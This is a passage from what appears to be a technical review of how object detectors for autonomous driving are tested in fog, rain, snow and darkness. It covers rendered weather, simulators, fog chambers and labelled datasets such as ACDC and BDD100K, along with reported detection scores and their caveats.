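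They collected Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs, to test whether training on rendered fog helps a detector in real fog. They took 51 with a phone around Zurich and found 50 on the web. Only 33 have labels complete enough to score a detector. They trained Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, first on clear Cityscapes images and then on the 550 foggy ones.

| Further training | Car AP | Person AP | Mean AP over 8 classes |
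|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Rendered fog, β = 0.01 | 34.6 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Rendered fog, β = 0.005 | 35.3 | 10.3 | 11.7 |

Car detection improved by almost five points, but person detection did not improve. These results are weak evidence because they come from only 33 photographs. The comparison also lacks a detector given the same extra training on the clear versions of the 550 images, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Foggy Driving has no clear photographs of the same streets, so it cannot be used to measure how much the fog itself reduces accuracy.

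The lightest fog may have worked best because most of the test photographs show light or medium fog. Sakaridis and colleagues later listed 21 of the 101 photographs as showing dense fog.

The quality of the depth maps matters too. In a parallel segmentation test, a network trained on fog from the repaired maps scored 37.8 on Foggy Driving, against 36.2 when the software filled each hole with the nearest depth value. Computer-generated scenes avoid the problem because their exact geometry is known. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced 25,000 such scenes in fog. Training on them gave better segmentation of real foggy streets than earlier approaches, and adding the earlier training data improved it further.

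### Rain in the air

Researchers have worked more on rendering rain in the air than on rendering its effects on the glass or the road. In the air, near drops leave streaks and distant ones merge into a haze.

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) adds falling rain to clear photographs at a chosen rate. Moderate rain is about 10 mm per hour, and heavy rain is more than 50. Outside the tropics, rain at 200 mm per hour usually lasts only a few minutes.

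Even at 50 mm of rain per hour, only 1.24% of the drops in view appear large enough to cover a pixel. The software draws the rest as haze, using a version of the fog equation in which attenuation grows with the rain rate R as 0.312·R^0.67 per kilometre. In this model, visibility is about 700 m at 50 mm per hour and 280 m at 200, so even a cloudburst hides distant objects no more than light fog does.

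A physical simulator calculates the path of each larger drop while the shutter is open. The software picks a matching streak from a library, stretches it along that path and sets its brightness. A raindrop acts as a lens that gathers light from an angle of 165 degrees, much wider than the camera's view, so to set the brightness the software has to estimate the light outside the frame from the photograph. Finally, it blurs streaks that are out of focus and restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

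Halder and colleagues ran six detectors on about 7,500 KITTI photographs with rendered rain. The detectors performed well at moderately high rain rates. At 200 mm per hour, each lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25% to 30%. Fog lowered the scores steadily as visibility shrank, but rain's effect was erratic because it depended on which objects the streaks covered.

### Training on rendered rain

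*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extended this work with a network that makes a clear street photograph look wet and gloomy. The network learns from separate collections of clear and rainy photographs, without matching pairs. It can't control the amount of rain, but the team could draw physically simulated streaks on top of its output.

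Both groups trained detectors on rendered rain and tested them on real photographs from nuScenes, which has weather labels.

| Study and detector | Extra training | Clear mAP | Real rain mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | None | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| | Simulated rain | 20.1 | 11.6 |
| Tremblay and colleagues, YOLOv2 | None | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| | Simulated rain | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| | Repainted images | 32.3 | 18.1 |
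| | Repainted images with simulated rain | 30.6 | 19.7 |

Training on every kind of rendered rain helped, but the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap between scores on clear and rainy photographs. Clear-weather scores also rose slightly after training on simulated rain, so part of the gain may come from the additional images. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements "quite modest". Another table in their paper gives different scores for the untrained YOLOv2, 24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain, but the loss is again about half.

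The rainy nuScenes photographs are dark, with blurred drops on the lens, but show no falling rain. Training on rain streaks still helped with these photographs, perhaps because it taught the detector to rely on features that survive many kinds of disturbance. The halved score must come from something other than streaks, such as the lens drops, the poor light, the wet roads or differences between the places filmed. Differences between places could matter a great deal because the rainy test set has only 15 scenes.

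How realistic the rain looked to people was a poor guide to its value for training. Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of images on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.77, repainted images 0.68 and simulated rain 0.44, but training with the simulated rain improved detection more than training with the repainted images did.

### Drops on the windscreen

In *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification* (2018), von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann argue that falling rain hardly affects detection unless it is extremely violent, and that drops resting on the glass deserve more attention. The first point fits the small losses that Halder and colleagues found at moderate rainfall rates.

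Their software builds a coloured 3D point cloud from a pair of stereo images. It models each drop as a slice of a sphere stuck to the windscreen. For every pixel that a drop covers, it traces a ray from the camera through the drop, bending it at both surfaces, and gives the pixel the colour of the scene point closest to the ray. The drop therefore shows a distorted image of the street.

On 450 KITTI images, these raindrops lowered a strong detector's mAP only from 81.8 to 80.6. The score for cars fell by 0.9 points, and the score for pedestrians fell by 4.0, from 55.2 to 51.2. A drop can hide most of a distant pedestrian while covering only part of a car. These losses are much smaller than in real nuScenes rain, where the score halved, but the nuScenes drops are on the lens itself, so each covers more of the view than it would on a windscreen farther away.

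In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues combined windscreen drops with falling rain and changes in brightness. Across all combinations, the average precision of Faster R-CNN ranged from 2.9 to 52.7. Brightness ranged from a quarter to twice the original, so rain alone may not explain the worst results. Retraining on the rendered rain gave better detection on real rainy photographs than retraining on random noise.

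Volk and colleagues also compared their rendered falling rain with real rain. They filmed one scene during rain averaging 52 mm per hour and again just after it stopped, then counted how many of 20 prominent image corners software could match to a separate dry picture.

| Scene | Corners matched, on average |
|---|---|
| Dry | 16.27 |
| Real rain, 52 mm per hour | 15.71 |
| Simulated rain, 40 mm per hour | 15.57 |
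| Simulated rain, 70 mm per hour | 13.86 |
| Simulated rain, 100 mm per hour | 13.14 |

They take this as close agreement. However, the real rain did slightly less harm than simulated rain of a lower intensity, and linear interpolation between the simulated values gives about 14.9 matches at 52 mm per hour. By that estimate, simulated rain causes more than twice the loss of matches that real rain does. Corner matching is also a much simpler task than detection.

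### Snow

Snow renderers can use most of the same methods as rain renderers. They place flakes at different distances, draw the near ones individually and merge the far ones into a haze. Flakes leave shorter streaks than raindrops because they fall more slowly, and they are white and opaque, whereas raindrops act as lenses. Mirza and colleagues cite a 2019 method from von Bernuth's group for adding realistic snow to existing photographs.

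Settled snow is much harder to render than falling snow. It covers lane markings, rounds off the outlines of parked cars and brightens the ground, so the software would need data on which surfaces face upwards and how much snow each one holds. A renderer that draws only falling flakes leaves the street bare, so a detector's score on its images is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a snow-covered road.

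### What the renderers leave out

The fog equation assumes that β is the same everywhere, but real fog is patchy. It also assumes one value of A for the whole picture, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally valid only in daytime. At night, headlamps and street lamps form halos in fog, and a car's own lights brighten the fog in front of it. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) list uniform daytime fog and the tiny real test set as main limitations of Foggy Cityscapes.

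Errors in the depth map cause errors in the fog. If the software places a car at 70 m instead of 50 m, then at β = 0.02 the car keeps 25% of its contrast instead of 37%. Tremblay and colleagues draw rain streaks without checking the scene's depth, so a drop that should be behind a car can appear in front of it.

Rendered fog may also have too little noise. The equation reduces the original photograph's noise along with its contrast, whereas a camera in real fog adds noise after the fog has reduced the contrast. A faint car may therefore be easier to detect in rendered fog than an equally faint one in real fog. The equation also describes amounts of light, but cameras store adjusted brightness values, and Cityscapes doesn't record the adjustment for each image.

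The road surface is the largest omission in simulated rain, since Halder and colleagues model neither wet surfaces nor splashes. The repainting network of Tremblay and colleagues does add reflections, but sometimes in impossible places, such as a pole's reflection where there is no pole. It also blurs the whole picture, probably because the rainy photographs it was trained on have drops on the lens.

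### Rendered weather beside real weather

Mirza and colleagues used Halder and colleagues' software to add fog and rain to KITTI images, then tested the detector YOLOv3 on these images and on real photographs from other datasets. The table gives mAP50 and the relative performance in each bad condition.

| Training data | Test images | mAP50 | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Clear | 77.5 | |
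| KITTI | Rendered rain | 69.0 | 89% |
| KITTI | Rendered fog | 34.2 | 44% |
| nuScenes | Real, day | 66.8 | |
| nuScenes | Real, rain | 60.2 | 90% |
| nuScenes | Real, night | 41.7 | 62% |
| A\*3D | Real, day | 68.9 | |
| A\*3D | Real, night | 36.5 | 53% |

The almost identical losses in rendered and real rain may be a coincidence. The loss in rendered rain depends on the chosen intensity, and the nuScenes detector had trained on 4,449 rainy photographs, while the KITTI detector had trained on none. Training on rain may also explain why Mirza and colleagues found a loss of only 10% in nuScenes rain, while Tremblay and colleagues, who had trained on clear images, found a loss of about 50%. On Waymo, average precision for cars fell from 42.1 by day to 32.5 in rain, though the rain set has only 199 images.

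Rendered fog reduced detection accuracy the most, especially for pedestrians, where average precision fell from 67.3 to 23.1. Mirza and colleagues had no real fog to check this result against. The drop also depends on the fog density they chose, and one of their example images has a visibility of only 20 m.

In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) trained RT-DETR on Pascal VOC photographs with rendered fog. The detector reached an AP50 of 81.7 on clear test photographs and 80.9 on those with rendered fog, but only 47.0 on RTTS, a collection of real hazy photographs. Some of this gap must come from the simpler scenes in Pascal VOC, but a detector that does well on rendered fog can still do far worse on real haze.

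*HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,000 drone photographs with rendered haze and 600 taken in real haze. The renderings use values of β around 0.045 per metre, which gives a visibility of about 67 m, and depth estimated by a neural network from each single photograph. Faster R-CNN trained on clear drone photographs scored 39.5 on the rendered haze and 21.5 on the real haze.

Much of that gap may come from the mix of vehicles. The score gives equal weight to cars, trucks and buses, but the 200 real test photographs contain 5,222 cars, 142 trucks and 179 buses. Feng and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on rendered haze and then on 400 of the real hazy photographs. That version scored almost as well on cars in real haze as in rendered haze (54.2 against 56.3), but much worse on trucks (12.5 against 30.5) and buses (33.5 against 59.3).

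The 400 real photographs seem to have helped a lot. VFNet, a one-stage detector, scored 25.6 on real haze without this staged training and 35.6 with it. Its score on rendered haze stayed at 49.5, so a test on rendered haze alone would not have shown the improvement.

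## Simulators, fog chambers and repeated recordings of the same scene

The quality of rendered fog depends on how accurately software estimates distances from a photograph. Some researchers avoid this estimation by simulating the whole scene, so that every distance is known, or by putting a real vehicle in real fog inside a hall. Others drive the same route repeatedly until the weather has changed. These methods keep the scene the same, or nearly so, while conditions change, but most cover only a few streets or a single vehicle.

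### Five drives in a game engine

Virtual KITTI recreates five real KITTI drives in a game engine, with the same roads, vehicles and movements, then renders each one again in different weather and light. The first version, from 2016, had 35 videos and about 17,000 frames, according to the survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) improved the graphics but kept the same geometry and vehicle paths.

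They ran Faster R-CNN, trained on real photographs, and passed its boxes to a tracker, which links each vehicle's boxes from frame to frame. The table shows the change in recall from the plain copy of each drive.

| Condition | First version | Virtual KITTI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | −4.0% | −0.3% |
| Morning | −5.5% | −0.9% |
| Sunset | −6.0% | −2.2% |
| Rain | −6.0% | −15.2% |
| Fog | −66.7% | −73.5% |

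Precision hardly changed in any of these conditions, so the system missed vehicles in fog but did not report vehicles that weren't there. A tracker can drop boxes that it fails to link, so the detector's own recall may have fallen less.

The two columns differ widely although the vehicles and their paths are identical. Cabon and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two versions implement each condition. So although a simulator can isolate the effect of its own rain very well, that effect may be quite unlike the effect of real rain.

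The simulated images were less effective than real ones for training. A system trained on the five real drives reached 88.3% recall on seven other real KITTI videos. Training on the simulated copies gave 64.3% with the old graphics and 75.1% with the new, so better graphics closed a little under half of the gap.

### Weather and traffic drawn independently

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,250 drives with fixed conditions, recorded in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Each drive starts from a random state, so a foggy drive has no exact counterpart in clear weather. But the software chooses the weather, the hour and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians independently at random. Fog is therefore as likely on a crowded road as on an empty one, and differences in traffic should average out over many drives.

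They trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime images only.

| Condition | mAP | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 46.9 | |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | 101% |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 88% |
| Rain | 41.3 | 88% |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 80% |
| Fog | 21.0 | 45% |
| Night | 15.4 | 33% |

The rainy drives also have heavy cloud, and the detector did no worse in them than under an overcast sky without rain, so the duller light may account for most of the drop in performance. In fog and rain, most errors were missed objects, because the class confidence fell below the threshold.

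Sun and colleagues checked the simulator by running three detectors on both SHIFT and the real photographs of BDD100K. The detectors ranked in the same order on both, and the pattern of losses was similar. The check is weakest for fog, which is very rare in BDD100K. The losses also differed in size between the datasets. Faster R-CNN kept 33% of its score at night in SHIFT, whereas the daytime-trained detector of Michaelis and colleagues kept 72% on BDD100K. SHIFT has more very small objects, which may explain part of the gap.

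Other simulated data can understate the effect of bad conditions. A segmentation model lost at most 10.6% of its score in the bad conditions of VIPER, a dataset from a video game, compared with 48.8% in SHIFT and 57.0% in BDD100K. Simulators can help rank detectors and conditions, but they are poor at predicting how much accuracy a detector will lose on the road.

SHIFT has another 600 drives in which one condition changes gradually, for example from noon to night and back. The simulator stores the exact height of the sun or density of the fog for every frame, so researchers can look for the point at which a detector begins to fail. *SCOPE* (2024) matches its scenes more closely, supplying each simulated scenario in sunshine, daytime rain and fog, and at night.

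Researchers can also reconstruct a real place in three dimensions and add weather to the reconstruction. *GSRAIN* (2026) does this with rainfall from 0 to 13 mm per hour. At one reconstructed junction, the detector YOLO26n's confidence for a nearby truck fell from 0.63 to 0.41 as the rain grew heavier, and at 8.5 mm per hour it misclassified the truck as a car. The older YOLOv10n misclassified the truck as a car even without rain, and its confidence in that label rose as the rain increased. This is only one truck, but the YOLOv10n result shows that rain does not always lower a detector's confidence.

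### Fog, rain and darkness together

Most tests change one condition at a time, although fog at night is common. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, applied combinations of up to three factors to 7,481 KITTI photographs, choosing from fog, low light, rain, falling snow and lying snow. With nine levels of each factor, this gave 4,201 settings. They scored vehicle detection by F1, which combines precision and recall, and looked for the settings where each detector reached 0.65. The last column gives the F1 in fog with a visibility of about 100 m combined with the strongest low light.

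| Detector | F1, clear | Settings with F1 of at least 0.65 | F1, fog and low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR | 0.699 | 489 | 0.667 |

YOLO11s is the best of the three on clear images and passes in the most settings, yet it is the only one that fails in this mixture of fog and darkness. RT-DETR passes in few settings partly because it starts only 0.05 above the requirement. All three detectors used a confidence threshold of 0.25, which may suit some better than others.

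Li and colleagues then used the pass-or-fail map of one detector to predict the results of another. The predictions were wrong 34.5% of the time, against 0.95% with the detector's own map. An engineer therefore can't assume that one detector's safe limits hold for its replacement. The weather is still added to photographs by software using estimated depth, so the weaknesses of rendered fog and rain remain.

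### Making fog in a hall

In a fog chamber, a real camera records through real droplets. The French research centre CEREMA runs a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It can make fog with small or large droplets. For *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), nozzles filled the chamber with fog until visibility fell to 10 m. Instruments measured the fog continuously as it thinned over about ten minutes to a visibility of more than 300 m.

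The short length limits what such a chamber can test. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, an object at the far end of a 30 m hall still keeps about 55% of its contrast, so only very dense fog has much effect there. *LIBRE* (2020) used a longer hall in Japan, with a 200 m track, but the laser scanners registered its artificial rain as separate vertical pillars, which natural rain does not form.

Researchers can also use chambers to check the fog equation. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) photographed targets of known reflectivity at measured distances in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber. The equation fitted the measured brightness from about 9 m onwards but failed at shorter distances, because the car's headlamps were the only light and did not fully cover the nearer targets. *SynFog* (2024) pairs a small fog box with an exact virtual copy to compare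 simulated images with photographs of the same colour chart.

### How far away a detector loses a car

In *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Rothmeier and Huber (2021) measured how detection changed with distance in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A dummy car started 1 m in front of a fixed camera and moved away at 20 km/h for 50 m, five times in clear air and five times in dense fog. The researchers ran eight versions of four detectors, all trained on COCO, on the resulting 2,200 frames. The versions of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN marked "3x" had been trained for three times as long as those marked "1x".

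| Detector | AP, clear air | AP, fog |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet-1x | 0.999 | 0.807 |
| RetinaNet-3x | 0.997 | 0.515 |
| Faster R-CNN-1x | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN-3x | 0.992 | 0.526 |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 |
| SSD-300 | 0.893 | 0.080 |
| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 |
| YOLOv3-spp | 0.907 | 0.068 |

The dummy's speed and the camera's frame rate give rough distances for the failures. The confidence scores of SSD, a one-stage detector, began to fall at about 15 m, and SSD found nothing beyond about 29 m. The other detectors' scores began to fall at about 24 m. These detectors still found the car in some frames at about 45 m, but with scores so near zero that a deployed system would discard the detections. Rothmeier and Huber could see the car clearly up to about 36 m and could often make it out until the end. The hall can produce fog with a visual range of 20 m, so the fog in this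 test was probably thinner than that.

SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN kept their boxes accurately on the car, with an IoU above 0.8, until they stopped detecting it. YOLOv3's boxes drifted off the car from about 24 m, which helps to explain its very low AP. Rothmeier and Huber suggest that longer training did harm by overfitting the detectors to clear images, but two pairs of models and one dummy car are too little evidence to establish this.

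*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) compared fog with rain and darkness in a hall at the same test centre. YOLOv5, trained on BDD100K, was used to detect a white Audi driving towards the camera from 20 m away. By day, the detector's confidence stayed near its dry level in rain, even at 98 mm per hour. In fog with a visibility of about 8 m, it reached that level only when the car was very close. In the dark, the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The hall was completely dark apart from the Audi's lights, whereas most streets have lamps and a driver's headlamps light the car ahead.

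These detectors date from about 2015 to 2020, so the measurements do not cover transformers or open-vocabulary models. Newer recordings cover greater distances. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) builds on recordings of sprinkler rain and fog of measured intensity on an outdoor track, with targets 10 to 112 m away, but it deals with removing rain from laser scans, not detecting objects in camera images. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small camera test in natural rain. The detector found pedestrians 100% of the time with a dry lens, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain when a jet of air kept the lens clearer. Together with the hall results, this suggests that water on the lens harms detection much more than rain in the air.

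Small objects are easier to photograph under controlled conditions than cars. The CURE-OR dataset contains photographs of everyday objects taken with several cameras, backgrounds and viewing angles. Software then adds faults such as blur and poor exposure. CURE-TSD applies graded faults to videos of traffic signs. Mirza and colleagues note that in its sister set, CURE-TSR, the bad weather comes from image processing or a game engine, and that performance drops as the weather worsens. These datasets tightly control the objects and camera positions, but their weather is as artificial as in other altered images.

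### Four sensors in the same fog

Bijelic and colleagues staged six street scenes in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of an oncoming car. They recorded the scenes in several kinds of light and at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m, and labelled 1,500 frames. They also drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, and labelled about 5,500 road images taken in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain.

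Their car carried an ordinary camera and three sensors that send out their own signal: lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; radar, which does so with radio waves; and a gated camera. The gated camera fires a laser flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which cuts out most of the light scattered back by nearer droplets. Bijelic and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on clear-weather data from each sensor, and another network on all four together. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty on the road recordings.

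| Sensor | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The camera scores slightly higher in dense fog than in clear air, but Bijelic and colleagues warn that the scenes differ between weather conditions. They say bad-weather scenes may have fewer cars, spaced farther apart, so fewer of them hide one another. The paper's counts support this, with roughly half as many labelled cars per frame in dense fog as in the whole dataset. Labelling probably raises the fog score too, because a car that fog hides from every sensor gets no box and can't count as a miss.

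Comparisons down a column are much safer, since all the sensors recorded the same scenes. Lidar lost more than half of its score in dense fog, where droplets reflect its pulses back before they reach the car ahead. The camera detector still found most of the labelled cars. Lidar also lowered the combined network's dense-fog score, which was about 6% higher without it. Radar's scores were low because the sensor returned at most 100 points per scan, so they are not evidence that fog blocks radio waves.

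### Driving the same route again

Oxford RobotCar and Boreas avoid some of this mismatch by each repeating a single route. The RobotCar team drove through central Oxford about 100 times over more than a year, and the Boreas team drove a route in Toronto 44 times over about a year. Both datasets include rain, snow and night but no fog, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). The buildings and junctions stay the same from drive to drive, and the recordings capture real weather affecting the air, the road and the lens at once, which no simulator or fog chamber fully reproduces.

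Li and colleagues point out that the vehicles on a stretch of road can change between visits. Mohamed and Huang (2026) note in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that fog also tends to keep vehicles and pedestrians off the streets. A detector may then score well on a foggy drive because the few cars present are close and in plain view. ACDC has matched clear pictures of the same places, but the traffic differs between the matched pictures too.

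The other obstacle is a shortage of labels. Both teams built their datasets mainly to test whether a car can work out its position in any season, so few objects have boxes around them, especially in bad weather. Testing detectors on traffic lights, signs and other fixed objects could avoid both problems, because annotators could mark each object once on a map and project its box into every drive. CATS-V2V, which Li and colleagues describe, already ties ten drives at each of ten places to a shared map. A test on fixed objects would show how rain or darkness affects the detection of a particular sign, but not of a pedestrian.

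## Driving photographs labelled by weather and time of day

Fog chambers and repeated routes cover few places, so most tests in real weather use photographs from ordinary driving. Researchers collect photographs from many streets, draw boxes around the objects in them, sort them by weather and time of day, and compare a detector's scores between the groups. The groups also differ in their streets and traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in scores is due to weather or time of day.

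### Dashcams, test cars and web searches

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these collections, uses dashcam videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded through the company Nexar. It contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, mostly from populous parts of the United States such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Annotators drew boxes for ten classes of object on the frame at the tenth second of each video, and gave that frame one of six weather tags and one of three times of day. The collection has about as many night videos as day videos.

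nuScenes comes from test cars driven in Boston and Singapore, each carrying six cameras, lidar and radar. Roughly a fifth of the labelled scenes show rain and about a tenth show night. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) comes from winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario, graded by how heavily it snowed. In both datasets, annotators used lidar to help draw three-dimensional boxes, so they could mark a car that snow or darkness hid from the camera.

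DAWN consists of 1,027 photographs from the web that show traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. It has no official division into training and test sets, as Taylor and colleagues note, so two studies that train on part of DAWN may test on different photographs. It also has no clear-weather photographs, so researchers have to take their baseline from another dataset.

| Dataset | Year | Place | Size | Conditions |
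|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 2018 | United States | 100,000 images | Six weather tags, three times of day |
| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 drives of 20 seconds | Clear, rain, night |
| CADC | 2020 | Waterloo, Canada | 7,000 labelled moments | Snow of varying intensity |
| DAWN | 2020 | Web images | 1,027 images | Fog, rain, snow, sand |
| Seeing Through Fog | 2020 | Northern Europe | 12,000 road samples | Clear, fog, rain, snow |
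| ACDC | 2021 | Switzerland | 4,006 adverse images, each with a clear partner | Fog, rain, snow, night |
| IDD-AW | 2023 | India | 5,000 image pairs | Fog, rain, snow, low light |
| MUSES | 2024 | Switzerland | 2,500 labelled scenes | Clear, fog, rain and snow, by day and night |

The more recent datasets mainly add sensors and finer labels rather than photographs. IDD-AW pairs each ordinary image with a near-infrared one. MUSES adds lidar, radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. It also covers each kind of weather by day and at night, so researchers can study fog and darkness separately.

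ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES have a class label for every pixel. Where the labels also distinguish individual objects, software can draw a box around each one. ACDC's labels distinguish individual vehicles and people, but not individual traffic lights and signs. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) derives boxes for the lights and signs from the pixel labels, a method that can put two touching signs in one box.

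### Day and night in BDD100K

Yu and colleagues measured how much a change of conditions within their own dataset of photographs affects detection. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on 30,000 daytime images, 30,000 from other hours, and 30,000 chosen at random. They measured performance as AP averaged over the strict COCO thresholds.

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at other hours |
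|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other hours | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime detector kept 77% of its score at night, close to the 72% that Michaelis and colleagues found on the same dataset. Training on the darker images recovered only 1.7 of the seven lost points, and training on the random mixture recovered 2.4. Most of the gap therefore remains even after training on many night scenes. Either the dark photographs contain less usable information, or their objects are harder to find for other reasons.

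Those other reasons can have a large effect. In a second experiment, a detector trained on city streets scored 29.5 on city streets and 26.5 elsewhere. This three-point drop from a change of surroundings is more than 40% of the drop that Yu and colleagues measured between daytime and other hours.

### A clear partner for every adverse photograph

*ACDC* (2021), by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who had earlier made Foggy Cityscapes, describes a dataset meant to hold the surroundings constant while conditions change. The team drove Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and drove the same roads again by day in clear weather. They used GPS positions to match each adverse frame with a clear frame from nearly the same spot, which produced 1,000 pairs each for fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 for night.

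The two pictures in a pair show the same buildings and road markings but different cars and pedestrians. The camera was outside the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A rainy picture therefore includes the effects of wet glass, which suits a study of real cars, while the clear picture paired with it was taken with no glass in front of the lens.

At first, ACDC's clear pictures served mainly as a labelling aid. An expanded version of the work, published in a journal in 2026, fully labels 1,503 of them and adds object detection to the dataset's tasks. Researchers can now score a detector on these clear pictures instead of using a baseline from another dataset.

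### Labelling what annotators can barely see

For each picture taken in adverse conditions, annotators worked in two stages. First they labelled only what they could make out in the picture itself and left doubtful regions blank. Then they used the matching picture taken in clear conditions to fill in as many of the blanks as they could. In one snowy scene, they left a patch at the lower right blank in the first stage and labelled it "road" in the second, because the clear picture showed road there.

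The software records which regions were blank after the first stage. This record, the invalid mask, marks the parts of the picture that a careful person could not identify without help. Researchers can then reward a model for low confidence in those regions instead of just counting a wrong answer against it.

*ACDC* tests how much these regions matter by giving a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, perfect knowledge of the mask, so that it is unsure in exactly the places where the annotators were. Its score under the uncertainty-aware measure rose from 59.2 to 67.1 at night and from 68.7 to 73.1 in fog, but only from 73.5 to 75.0 in rain and from 70.5 to 72.0 in snow. The annotators could evidently make out less of the scene at night and in fog than in rain or snow. Using the network's own confidence instead of the mask gave slightly lower scores than treating every pixel as certain.

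The second stage works well for roads, walls and kerbs, which stay in place, but helps much less with the objects that matter most in detection. The team took the clear partner picture on another day, so a pedestrian completely hidden by fog doesn't appear in it either. The annotators therefore draw no box for the pedestrian, who can't count as a miss, just like the hidden cars in Bijelic and colleagues' road recordings.

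### Five detectors trained only on clear days

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent test of detectors on ACDC. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and measured baseline performance on 3,563 others from the same dataset. They then ran the detectors on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night photographs without adapting them to those conditions (source-only training), so the scores show how well the detectors generalise on their own.

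The detectors were three one-stage models (the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and the transformer DETR. The task was to detect cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives each detector's mAP50 in clear weather, the percentage it lost in each condition, and the average share of its clear-weather score that it retained across the four conditions.

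| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 74.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 74.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 68.6% |

Night did the most harm to every detector, and fog did almost none. Three of the zeros in the fog column are improvements that the formula used by Mahin and colleagues replaces with zero. The class scores show that Faster R-CNN rose from 55.9 in clear weather to 60.0 in fog, and that the two YOLO models with a zero improved by about half a point each.

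The retained share includes these gains, so fog raises it considerably. When only rain, snow and night are averaged, the detectors kept 59% to 71% of their scores in clear conditions. Faster R-CNN still ranks first and DETR last.

YOLO11m scored higher than Faster R-CNN in all four conditions, for example 31.7 against 27.8 at night, although it lost a larger share of a much higher score. Faster R-CNN's lead in the ratio therefore does not make it the best choice for a car.

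DETR's results are weak evidence about transformers in general. Its score in clear weather is less than half of YOLO11m's, so something other than bad weather limited it. Mahin and colleagues trained all five models with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, and for the same 100 passes through the data. These settings may have suited DETR badly.

Mahin and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence in its boxes and the share of those boxes that are right. The error stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the YOLO models. It rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.24–0.28 on ACDC for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.53–0.58 for DETR.

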